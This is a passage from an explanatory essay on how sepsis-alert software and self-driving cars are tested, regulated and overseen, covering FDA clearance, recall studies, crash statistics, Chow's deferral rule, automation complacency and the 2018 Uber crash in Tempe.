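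The labels behind these figures are cheap because software can produce them from patient records. The Massachusetts hospitals retrained the model on about 250,000 encounters, and software can identify the sepsis cases by looking for organ damage together with orders for cultures and antibiotics. But a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated has no such orders and is labelled "no sepsis". The model then learns to treat similar patients as safe, and the test counts it as correct when it raises no alert for them. It would be sensible to pay doctors to review a sample of untreated patients who died or suddenly worsened, even though their labels cost more.

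Wong and colleagues write that the AUC of Epic's revised model is generally lower than the published results for three hospital-developed systems (TREWS, COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch), but higher than those for more widely used models and simple clinical scores. These results come from different hospitals and patients, so they don't establish which system is best.

Evidence that any of these systems helps patients is scarcer. Only three of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, measured what happened after hospitals started using the alarms. One was a randomized trial in Thailand. In the alarm group, 68 percent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60 percent under usual care. This is stronger evidence that the alarms changed treatment than the TREWS study provides,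 because assignment was random, but faster antibiotics don't by themselves show that fewer patients died.

### Predicting heart and circulation problems

Some monitors predict heart or circulation problems, such as a fall in blood pressure during surgery. Suppose such a monitor has the same catch rate and false-alarm rate as the ward monitor above, but a fifth of the periods it assesses are dangerous. Then 82 percent of its alarms would be true, compared with 15 percent on the ward.

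False alarms and missed events also have different consequences in the operating theatre than on the ward. An anaesthetist is already beside the patient, so checking an alarm takes seconds and F is small. F rises if the anaesthetist responds to a false alarm with a drug that has risks of its own. M depends on how much time the warning gives, because missing a fall in blood pressure does little harm if the anaesthetist would notice and correct it within a minute anyway. An accuracy target set for the ward would be a poor guide for the operating theatre.

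### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls such a product an adjunctive predictive cardiovascular indicator. "Adjunctive" means that clinicians use it alongside other information. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Adjunctive Predictive Cardiovascular Indicator* (2022) put these devices in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and set special requirements for them. Sepsis software is also in class II.

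Most AI devices reach the market through a process called 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This process does not require prospective testing on people. A new type of device can instead go through the De Novo process, in which the company must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). Later products can then claim equivalence to that device.

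Sepsis software followed this pattern. Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore went through De Novo, and in April 2026 the FDA cleared a monitor from Bayesian Health, which sells TREWS, as substantially equivalent to ImmunoScore. According to the clearance document (FDA, 2026), ImmunoScore makes one prediction, from up to 22 inputs, for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. Bayesian's monitor uses 115 inputs and continuously assesses every adult patient, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis.

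This difference matters because sepsis is much rarer among all patients than among those whose doctors suspect it. Suppose, for illustration, that both devices caught 80 percent of sepsis cases and gave no warning for 85 percent of patients without it. If 20 percent of suspected patients had sepsis, 57 percent of ImmunoScore's warnings would be correct. If 3 percent of all patients had it, only 14 percent of the Bayesian monitor's warnings would be correct. Two devices with the same purpose and error rates can therefore place very different burdens on staff.

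The clearance bars clinicians from diagnosing sepsis on the monitor's warning alone. It also lists patients for whom the monitor is not validated, including children, maternity patients and people who had surgery in the past 90 minutes. These limits work like a driving system's operating domain.

After clearance, the company has to decide whether each software change is significant enough to need a new 510(k) application, and the FDA publishes guidance on how to decide. Even if a change doesn't need an application, the company must review, approve and document it. The company can also ask the FDA to clear a plan for specified future changes, then make them without applying again. TechTarget notes that the agency finalized guidance at the end of 2024 to simplify the process for AI devices.

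Retraining can change what a score means, so a hospital may need to reset its alarm threshold after an update. Across the four health systems in the 2026 Epic test, the threshold that caught 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 to 37. A hospital that kept its old threshold after a similar shift could get far more or far fewer alarms.

### Recalls of AI devices with little clinical testing

Few companies publish evidence that their devices help patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 2025. They could link only 34 to registered clinical trials, and only three had trials that measured patient outcomes such as death or readmission. They looked for trial registrations on the FDA's summary pages, so they would have missed any trials not mentioned there. The FDA may also have seen test results that companies never published.

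Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined whether devices with less testing are recalled more often. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, they matched 950 AI devices with FDA recall records. Sixty devices accounted for 182 recall events, and 43 percent of those events came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events. After adjustment for factors such as medical specialty and company type, devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. A health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

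*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 903 devices. Companies recalled 7.8 percent of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 percent of those with one. Most of that difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for other features. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of recall within a year at 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped widely. Whether the product included hardware made a larger difference. Companies recalled 12.1 percent of products that combined software with a device and 2.1 percent of software-only products.

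These findings are weak evidence that more testing before sale would prevent recalls. The two studies drew on largely the same FDA list, so they do not independently confirm each other. Recalls are also a poor measure of accuracy, because a hospital may never notice that a monitor misses a tenth of its cases, and a careful company may recall a product for a minor fault. In Lee and colleagues' data, publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but large companies also sell to more hospitals, so users have more chances to find faults.

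### The cost of waiting for evidence

Stricter requirements before sale would also delay patients' access to useful devices. The FDA received Bayesian's application on 6 March 2025 and cleared the monitor on 30 April 2026, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). Suppose a monitor would prevent 1 percent of adult sepsis deaths if every American hospital used it. At 350,000 deaths a year, about 4,000 people whom the monitor would have saved would die during a delay of nearly 14 months, and a large trial before clearance could add years to the delay.

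The actual harm from that delay was probably far smaller. Hospitals take time to adopt any new system, and the five in the 2022 study were using TREWS long before the clearance. The FDA's dates also don't show how much of the time Bayesian spent answering the agency's questions. Still, the argument is strong for a device that already has good evidence, and much weaker for one like the first Epic model, which missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan and generated thousands of false alarms.

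Companies have little financial reason to test whether their monitors help patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors reward startups more for clearance than for evidence of benefit to patients, and that insurers pay for cleared devices even without that evidence. A trial costs money and may produce a disappointing result, so a company that can sell its monitor without one will often do so.

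Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances expire unless the company supplies confirming data. Useful monitors could then reach patients early, and poor ones would eventually lose clearance. However, the first patients would bear more of the risk, and the FDA would have to withdraw products that hospitals had already built into their routines. Hospitals are slow to replace weak monitors on their own. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using Epic's original sepsis model, nearly three years after the company released the better one.

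An expiry date would affect only products that need clearance. CIDRAP reports that Bayesian describes its monitor as the first FDA-cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. If that is right, Epic's models reached hundreds of hospitals without clearance for that use, and stricter FDA rules would have put Bayesian at a further disadvantage unless the agency had also applied them to Epic.

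## What does it cost to show that a system is safe enough?

A hospital group sees enough sepsis cases to measure how many of them a monitor catches. But fatal crashes are so rare per mile that a self-driving car company may need hundreds of millions of miles of driving to learn whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The cost of that evidence depends partly on how safe the cars have to be.

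### Three standards for a driving system

The easiest standard to measure is the average human driver. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives the American death rate from road crashes in 2013 as 1.09 per 100 million miles. That average includes people who drive badly. Alcohol was a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 percent and fatigue in 2.5 percent. If those crashes never overlapped and careful driving would have prevented them all, the rate would fall to about 0.51. On those assumptions, a system that only matched the average driver would kill about twice as many people per mile as a careful driver.

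Waymo tests how well its software avoids collisions by comparing it with an imaginary driver who is sober and always looking at the danger. The company cannot compare its crash rate with that of real drivers like this, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

A third standard, long used in British safety law, requires a system to be as safe as is reasonably practicable. The company must keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent. In the earlier example, 400,000 images cost $2 million and prevented $4 million of expected harm, so the company would have to buy them even if its cars already outperformed every human driver. Waymo's goal before it releases a system is the "absence of unreasonable risk", which also depends on a judgement about what is reasonable and does not set a crash rate.

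### Releasing a system that is only slightly better

The best-known argument for a low standard also comes from RAND. In *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled 500 scenarios for introducing automated cars. They compared releasing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Early release could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. It saved more lives in the short term under nearly all the conditions they tried, and in the long term under all of them.

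The initial 10 percent improvement in safety accounts for few of those lives saved. If automated cars drove a tenth of all American miles and were 10 percent safer, they would prevent about 330 of some 33,000 deaths a year, or roughly 10,000 over 30 years. The larger totals require many more cars and a system that keeps getting safer. The argument therefore depends on cars improving sooner if they are put on the road early. That is plausible for rare situations, which a large fleet encounters more often, but less so for ordinary driving, where more data soon brings little improvement.

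Critics object to judging safety by the total number of deaths. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, lists several things the total leaves out, including risk transferred from one group to another, negligent driving, and behaviour that destroys public trust. Suppose human drivers kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians, and an automated system would kill 55 occupants and 35 pedestrians over the same distance. Total deaths fall by 10 percent, but deaths among pedestrians, who never chose to use the system, rise by 75 percent.

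Trust also affects how many lives are saved. Early release may delay the improvement it was supposed to bring if a shocking crash leads regulators to suspend a company's driverless permits, as California did with Cruise's.

These objections weaken as the system's advantage grows. In the same example, a system that was 90 percent safer would kill ten people, so even if all ten were pedestrians, fewer pedestrians would die than before. A system that was only 10 percent safer could kill more pedestrians than before, and its advantage would also be very hard to demonstrate.

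### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death, and its true death rate is r per mile. The chance of such a clean record is about e^(−rn), which shrinks as r rises. Statisticians often look for the rate at which the chance is only 5 percent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = 3.0 and r = 3/n

If the true rate were above 3/n, the fleet would have had at least a 95 percent chance of causing a death by now. The company can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

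To show that its rate is no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the company must drive 275 million miles without a death (3.0 divided by 0.0000000109). Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do this. Waymo's fleet, which was driving more than 4 million miles a week by June 2026, would take about 16 months. Showing that the rate is no higher than the careful driver's 0.51 would take about 590 million miles without a death.

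Many good systems would fail this test. A system exactly as safe as the average driver would have a 5 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The chance would be 22 percent for a system with half the death rate and 74 percent for one with a tenth of it. If one death occurs, the company needs 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its rate to within 20 percent and to show that it is 20 percent better than human drivers. The costs in this table use the earlier illustrative price of $50 an hour at 25 miles an hour, or $2 a mile.

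| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles ($550 million) | 3.9 million miles ($8 million) | 1.6 million miles ($3 million) |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles ($18 billion) | 125 million miles ($250 million) | 51 million miles ($102 million) |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion miles ($22 billion) | 161 million miles ($322 million) | 65 million miles ($130 million) |

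The last row assumes that the company wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The formula for the number of miles is:

n = a × (2.487/(h − a))²

Here h is the human rate per mile, a is the automated system's rate, and 2.487 depends on the chosen confidence levels. The gap between the rates is squared, so a smaller advantage takes far more driving to detect. For the 10 percent advantage in RAND's early-release policy, the formula gives 51 billion miles, or about 245 years at Waymo's pace. A regulator who adopted that policy could not check whether a system met the policy's threshold for deaths, and would have to rely on injuries or other indirect evidence.

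Even these figures are optimistic. They are based on a fixed, known death rate for human drivers, but that rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Test drives before launch also usually include a safety driver. When that person takes over, the company has to work out whether the car would have crashed, so its count of failures is partly an estimate.

### One failure in a billion hours

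Engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. At an average speed of 25 miles an hour, human drivers cause about one death per 3.7 million hours of driving. The aircraft-style target of one failure per billion hours is about 270 times stricter. By the rule of three, a company would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets that target, which would take a single machine about 342,000 years of continuous running.

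In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) made the argument at NASA with an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A machine that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 such machines running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

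They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the curve. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. The fitted curve reached the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would have taken about 340,000 years of testing.

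The other method is to run three separately written programs and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each fails once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But programmers can make the same mistakes, much as labellers do. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A car company that adds a second sensor or a backup program may well make its cars safer, but it cannot prove a tiny failure rate by multiplying two larger ones.

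Later work has not removed the difficulty. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that anyone can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" reliability. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability with statistical tests, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

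Testing takes much less time for systems that make few decisions, because engineers can run them faster than real time. In Butler and Finelli's example, if each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second to 32 years for one with one input an hour. A monitor that makes hourly predictions is like the second system, and the events it looks for are common. A 60 percent catch rate measured on 1,000 sepsis cases is accurate to within about three percentage points. At the Michigan hospital's rate of sepsis, records of about 15,000 past hospitalizations would supply those cases. The records could not show whether staff would have acted on the alarms, so the expensive part of proving a monitor's value is the trial on real wards.

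### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's cars have driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's lowest estimate of the distance needed to show safety in terms of deaths. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company calculates that they had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 percent. Those figures imply three crashes, compared with about 58 predicted by its benchmark.

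| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Rear-end crash with an injury | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The intervals in the last column allow for chance in Waymo's counts but treat the human benchmark as exact. Because there were only three serious crashes, chance could have changed the count considerably. If Waymo's true rate averaged nine such crashes over this distance, there would be about a 2 percent chance of seeing three or fewer. An average of nine would still be 84 percent below the benchmark.

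According to these figures, Waymo has not reduced the total by moving risk onto pedestrians. The smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes. A driver behind the Waymo may have caused many of these, but Waymo counts every crash in which its car made contact, whoever was at fault.

### How fair is the comparison?

Waymo takes its crash data from reports that American regulators require. It builds the human benchmark from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Dense areas have higher crash rates, so a simple county average would make the comparison unfair to Waymo.

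It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If two human drivers collide, both have crashed, but the police record only one crash. Dividing the number of crashes by everyone's mileage would understate how often an individual driver crashes, and would make Waymo look 1.8 times worse by comparison.

Some of the remaining errors make human drivers look safer than they are. About 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and Waymo adjusts for this in its figure for all injuries but not in those for serious injuries or airbags. Other errors favour Waymo, which leaves a crash out of the serious category if it has not obtained the police report. Three more crashes in that category would lower the reduction from 95 to 90 percent. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but the mileage data do not allow an adjustment for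 the time of day.

Newer cars are safer than older ones, which could exaggerate the software's contribution. Waymo describes a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that checked for this using insurance claims from 25 million miles of driving. Waymo's injury claims were 92 percent lower than those of all human drivers and 90 percent lower than those of people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

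Most of these analyses come from Waymo or its partners, and critics have called for more independent ones, as Quartz notes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, has since published its own comparison, based on about 50 million Waymo miles in four cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. For crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68 percent overall but only 35 percent in San Francisco, and Waymo did 4 percent worse than human drivers in a small sample from Austin. The institute still relied on Waymo for the mileage, which companies do not have to publish.

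None of these weaknesses looks large enough to overturn the main result. The 95 percent interval would include the human rate only if the benchmark for serious crashes were more than six times too high. There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the city streets where they operate.

Raw crash counts can make a fleet look less safe even when its crash rate is falling. Waymo reported 219 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, up from 69 the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). But its fleet had grown, and its crash rate per million miles was falling, the newspaper found in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

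### What the record says about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths, because it has driven too few miles for the result to be statistically significant. Even if none of its cars had been in a fatal crash, the upper limit on its death rate under the rule of three would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the national average of 1.09.

Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, though the company did not appear to be at fault in any of those the Los Angeles Times describes. At least two happened before July 2026, one in San Francisco and one in Arizona. With two fatal crashes, the upper limit is 6.3/n, or about 2.3 per 100 million miles, twice the national average. The comparison is rough, since the national rate counts deaths rather than crashes and includes freeways and country roads. Even so, mileage alone cannot yet show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people.

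The injury figures make it likely that Waymo's cars also have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, because the same kinds of crash cause serious injuries and deaths, and the cars do not speed or have drunk drivers. The inference would fail if the software had a rare fault that killed people without first causing many injuries, such as driving at full speed into a lane full of roadworkers.

### New software and new roads

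The rule of three assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test. Waymo keeps changing its software and pools the miles from every version. It defends pooling as normal practice in safety research, and the pooled miles show whether the service as a whole has been safer than human driving, but they are weaker evidence about a new release. The update behind Waymo's school-bus recall changed how the cars behaved in one rare situation, and millions of good miles with earlier software could not have revealed the fault.

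Suppose a company drives 4 million miles a week and releases new software every month. Each version covers about 17 million miles. Human drivers would have 3.6 serious crashes over that distance at Waymo's benchmark rate of 0.21 per million miles, so a month without one would be just enough to show that the new version is safer than human drivers. No version would be in use long enough to show the same for deaths. If a change is small, the company can count some of the miles driven by earlier versions, but how many is a matter of judgement.

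Evidence also loses value when the cars move to a new place. According to Waymo (2026), human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the first 5.4 million miles its cars drove in Atlanta. Its cars had none, but a system no better than human drivers would have a 30 percent chance of the same result. More common crashes were more informative. Waymo's cars had 94 percent fewer crashes with airbag deployments than human drivers would have had, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

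Waymo operates in 15 cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), but its statistics cover only five areas and include no freeways and no appreciable snow. The 95 percent figure alone would not have warned a regulator about the construction-zone incidents that led California to bar Waymo from its freeways. Kelety reports that the state will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions", a condition that specifies no number of miles.

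### Simulating crashes that have already happened

A company can skip much of this driving by testing its software on crashes that other people have had. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

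Human drivers travel about 90 million miles per death, so each simulated crash replaces a great deal of driving. The second result is more informative because responding to somebody else's mistake requires quick and accurate judgement, whereas software will avoid many crashes that began with a driver speeding or running a red light if it simply follows those rules.

However, the method can test only crashes that humans have had, which are unlikely to include a car leaving a stopped school bus because its software classifies the car as being in the way. The results also depend on how realistically the simulation models sensors and other road users. Waymo's result is good evidence that its software would prevent many deaths that now occur, but it does not measure how many new ones the software might cause.

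### Testing dangerous situations directly

Instead of waiting for danger to occur on the road, engineers can stage it repeatedly on a closed course. They then combine the results with an estimate of how often each situation arises:

harm per mile = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + …

Here f is how often a situation occurs per mile, and p is the chance that the system causes harm in that situation. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once per 100,000 miles. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a collision show that p is below 1 percent. Meeting the situation 300 times on the road would take 30 million miles and cost $60 million at $2 a mile. Staging it 300 times would cost $60,000 at an illustrative $200 per trial.

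Even 300 successes may not be enough. A 1 percent chance of a collision in this situation would mean one collision per 10 million miles. If a tenth of those were fatal, this situation alone would cause one death per 100 million miles, nearly as many as human drivers cause in all situations combined. Showing that the chance of a collision is no more than 0.01 percent would require 30,000 successful trials, which would cost $6 million and take far longer to stage.

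The sum is also only as good as the list of situations. Kalra and Paddock recommended scenario testing in 2016 but did not estimate how many miles it could replace, and warned that uncertainty would remain. Waymo's parking-lot tests with school buses in Austin did not stop its cars from illegally passing buses, according to the school district, though the tests lasted only four hours.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

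No single method covers everything, so companies combine several in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The National Academies committee cites UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as an example of how to build one. The company must support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning, and update the case as the system changes.

A self-driving car company might start by claiming that its cars pose no unreasonable risk on city streets. It would then list the hazards and make a narrower claim about each, such as that the car will stop for a pedestrian at night. It would support that claim with results from labelled pictures, closed-course trials, simulation and earlier driving. An assessor could challenge each part, for example by pointing out that the same labelling errors appear in the training and test pictures. For conventional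 software, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a claim holds. The committee notes that such proofs do not scale to large neural networks, which is why much of a driving system's safety case depends on tests.

Waymo says it prepares a safety case before it releases a system and later uses its crash record to check whether the process worked. The 95 percent reduction in serious crashes suggests that the process has worked well on city streets. But Waymo presumably used the same process to approve its freeway service, so a thorough safety case can still miss an important hazard. Waymo also writes its own safety cases and loses money if it decides to delay a release, which is a good reason to pay for an outside assessor.

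Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies, with rules that change as the evidence comes in. A regulator could limit the size of a company's fleet according to which types of crash the company has driven enough miles to assess. At Waymo's benchmark rates, about 800,000 miles without any injury would show that a system injures people less often than human drivers do, and about 14 million without a serious injury would show the same for serious crashes. At $2 a mile, that driving would cost $1.6 million and $29 million respectively, compared with $550 million to show the same for deaths. A serious fault would probably show up while the system had only a few cars on the road.

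## Can people overseeing a system in operation make up for cheaper training?

A company whose system makes too many mistakes can pay people to catch the mistakes during operation instead of paying for more training. The system can refer doubtful cases to a person, or a person can watch everything it does and step in when it goes wrong. Referring cases takes much less human time, but it works only if the system refers the right cases early enough and the person answers correctly.

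### Handing over doubtful cases

Deferral means handing a case to a person when the system is not confident enough. A review is worth paying for when the expected cost of the system's error exceeds the cost of the review:

pL > c

Here p is the probability that the system's answer is wrong, L is the loss if it is wrong, and c is the price of a review. Engineers call this Chow's rule. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, credits the idea to Chow's 1970 paper. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states a general form of the rule in which one error, such as a missed pedestrian, can count for more than another, such as a misread speed limit.

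Suppose a review costs $2 and an error costs $10,000. The system should send a case to a reviewer if the chance of error is more than one in 5,000. If it flags 5 percent of a million cases, the reviews cost $100,000. Suppose also that the system would make 1,000 errors in the million cases, 900 of them in flagged cases. Without reviews, those errors would cost $10 million. A reviewer who is always right would leave 100 errors, bringing the total cost, including reviews, to $1.1 million.

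The system only needs to estimate the probability of error well enough to tell which side of the threshold each case falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a review costs a fifth as much as an error. The system should then answer whenever it is more than 80 percent sure, whether it is 88 or 96 percent sure. That threshold is fairly easy to apply, but the one in the $2 example is much harder, because the system has to separate cases with a one-in-4,000 chance of error from cases with a one-in-6,000 chance. To show that the error rate among unflagged cases is below 0.02 percent, a company would have to check 15,000 of them without finding an error, by the rule of three. Those checks would cost $30,000.

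### Misplaced confidence and mistaken reviewers

Now suppose the system is overconfident, and 600 of its 1,000 errors are in the cases it did not flag. Reviews still cost $100,000, but the remaining errors cost $6 million. The company would do better to review all million cases for $2 million. A random check of 10,000 unflagged cases would have revealed the problem for $20,000, because it would have found about six errors where the company expected one. As with active learning, though, the check could easily miss errors concentrated in a rare group.

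Reviewers also make mistakes. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), which studies models that pass difficult cases to a second model, notes that Chow's rule assumes that whoever takes over is always right. If the reviewer is wrong with probability r, a review is worth its price only when:

(p − r)L > c

If the reviewer is wrong in one case in 200, the threshold rises from 0.02 to 0.52 percent. On the 50,000 flagged cases, this reviewer would make 250 errors where the system would have made 900, so the reviews are still worth their cost. But extra human review can make an accurate system worse. If the same person decided all million cases, there would be 5,000 errors, five times as many as the system makes alone.

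According to the survey, researchers usually assume that every review costs the same. But doubtful cases probably take longer than average, and reviewers are more likely to get them wrong. A company that measures its reviewers on ordinary cases will underestimate both the cost of a review (c) and the reviewers' error rate (r).

### Why people watch reliable machines badly

Unlike a reviewer, a safety driver has nobody to flag the difficult moments, and so has to watch for hours and notice the one that matters. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) concludes from decades of research that people are very poor at this. Researchers call the problem automation complacency, meaning that people monitor an automated system less carefully than they should, typically because it seldom fails. They have found it in air traffic control,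 aviation crashes and simulated industrial plants, and the NTSB had already found it in the grounding of a passenger ship.

Complacency gets worse as the machine gets better. Suppose a driving system makes a dangerous error once per 1,000 hours and its safety driver catches 90 percent of them. One error in 10,000 hours gets through. The company then improves the software tenfold, but the driver, who now sees a dangerous error only once in five years of full-time work, catches only half. One error in 20,000 hours gets through. The software is ten times better, but the car is only twice as safe. (These catch rates are illustrative.)

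The rate at which safety drivers miss the software's errors depends on how often the software makes them, so a company can't calculate the risk by multiplying the software's error rate by a fixed human error rate. A company that tests its drivers on an early, error-prone version of the software will also overestimate how well they will supervise a later, more reliable one.

### The crash in Tempe

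On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was controlling the car, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds, it switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

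| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies it as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
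| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The one-second delay was deliberate. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, which could have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it gave her no warning. When the alert sounded, the car was about 12 feet from the woman, and it hit her at 39 mph.

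An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time, according to the investigators. The operator in the car had placed her phone at the bottom of the centre console. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds at a stretch, and her video-service account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no activity.

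The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent it. Uber rarely looked at the recordings from the cameras pointed at its operators, yet it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in less than a year. The operator in Tempe had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, had never received a reprimand and had earned a performance reward the previous quarter.

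Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one person watched the road and the other recorded how the software behaved. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. It argued that a new tablet had made the recording easier. The investigators replied that the remaining operator now had more to do, sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague beside her to remind her to pay attention. After the crash, Uber went back to two people.

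Better software could have made the operator's attention much less important. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely saw people crossing away from crosswalks, so the company should have been able to find examples of this situation. In Uber's own simulation, a version of the software from six months later recognised the woman and braked more than four seconds before impact. Uber had also switched off the car's factory emergency braking because the radars interfered with each other. Volvo's simulations suggest that this braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Both companies had a reason to want these results, but in an independent British test on a closed course, the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

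### What remote assistants do

Companies that run driverless cars still employ people to help the cars from a distance. At Waymo, these assistants do not watch the cars continuously. A car sends a question, an assistant answers it, and the software can use or reject the advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Remote assistance is therefore a form of deferral, and it avoids much of the problem of keeping people vigilant.

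The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to whether the car may pass an emergency vehicle, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp*. Most exchanges last a few seconds, and the car usually solves the problem before anyone answers. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gives an unusual road closure as an example of when Aurora's driverless trucks would request help. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

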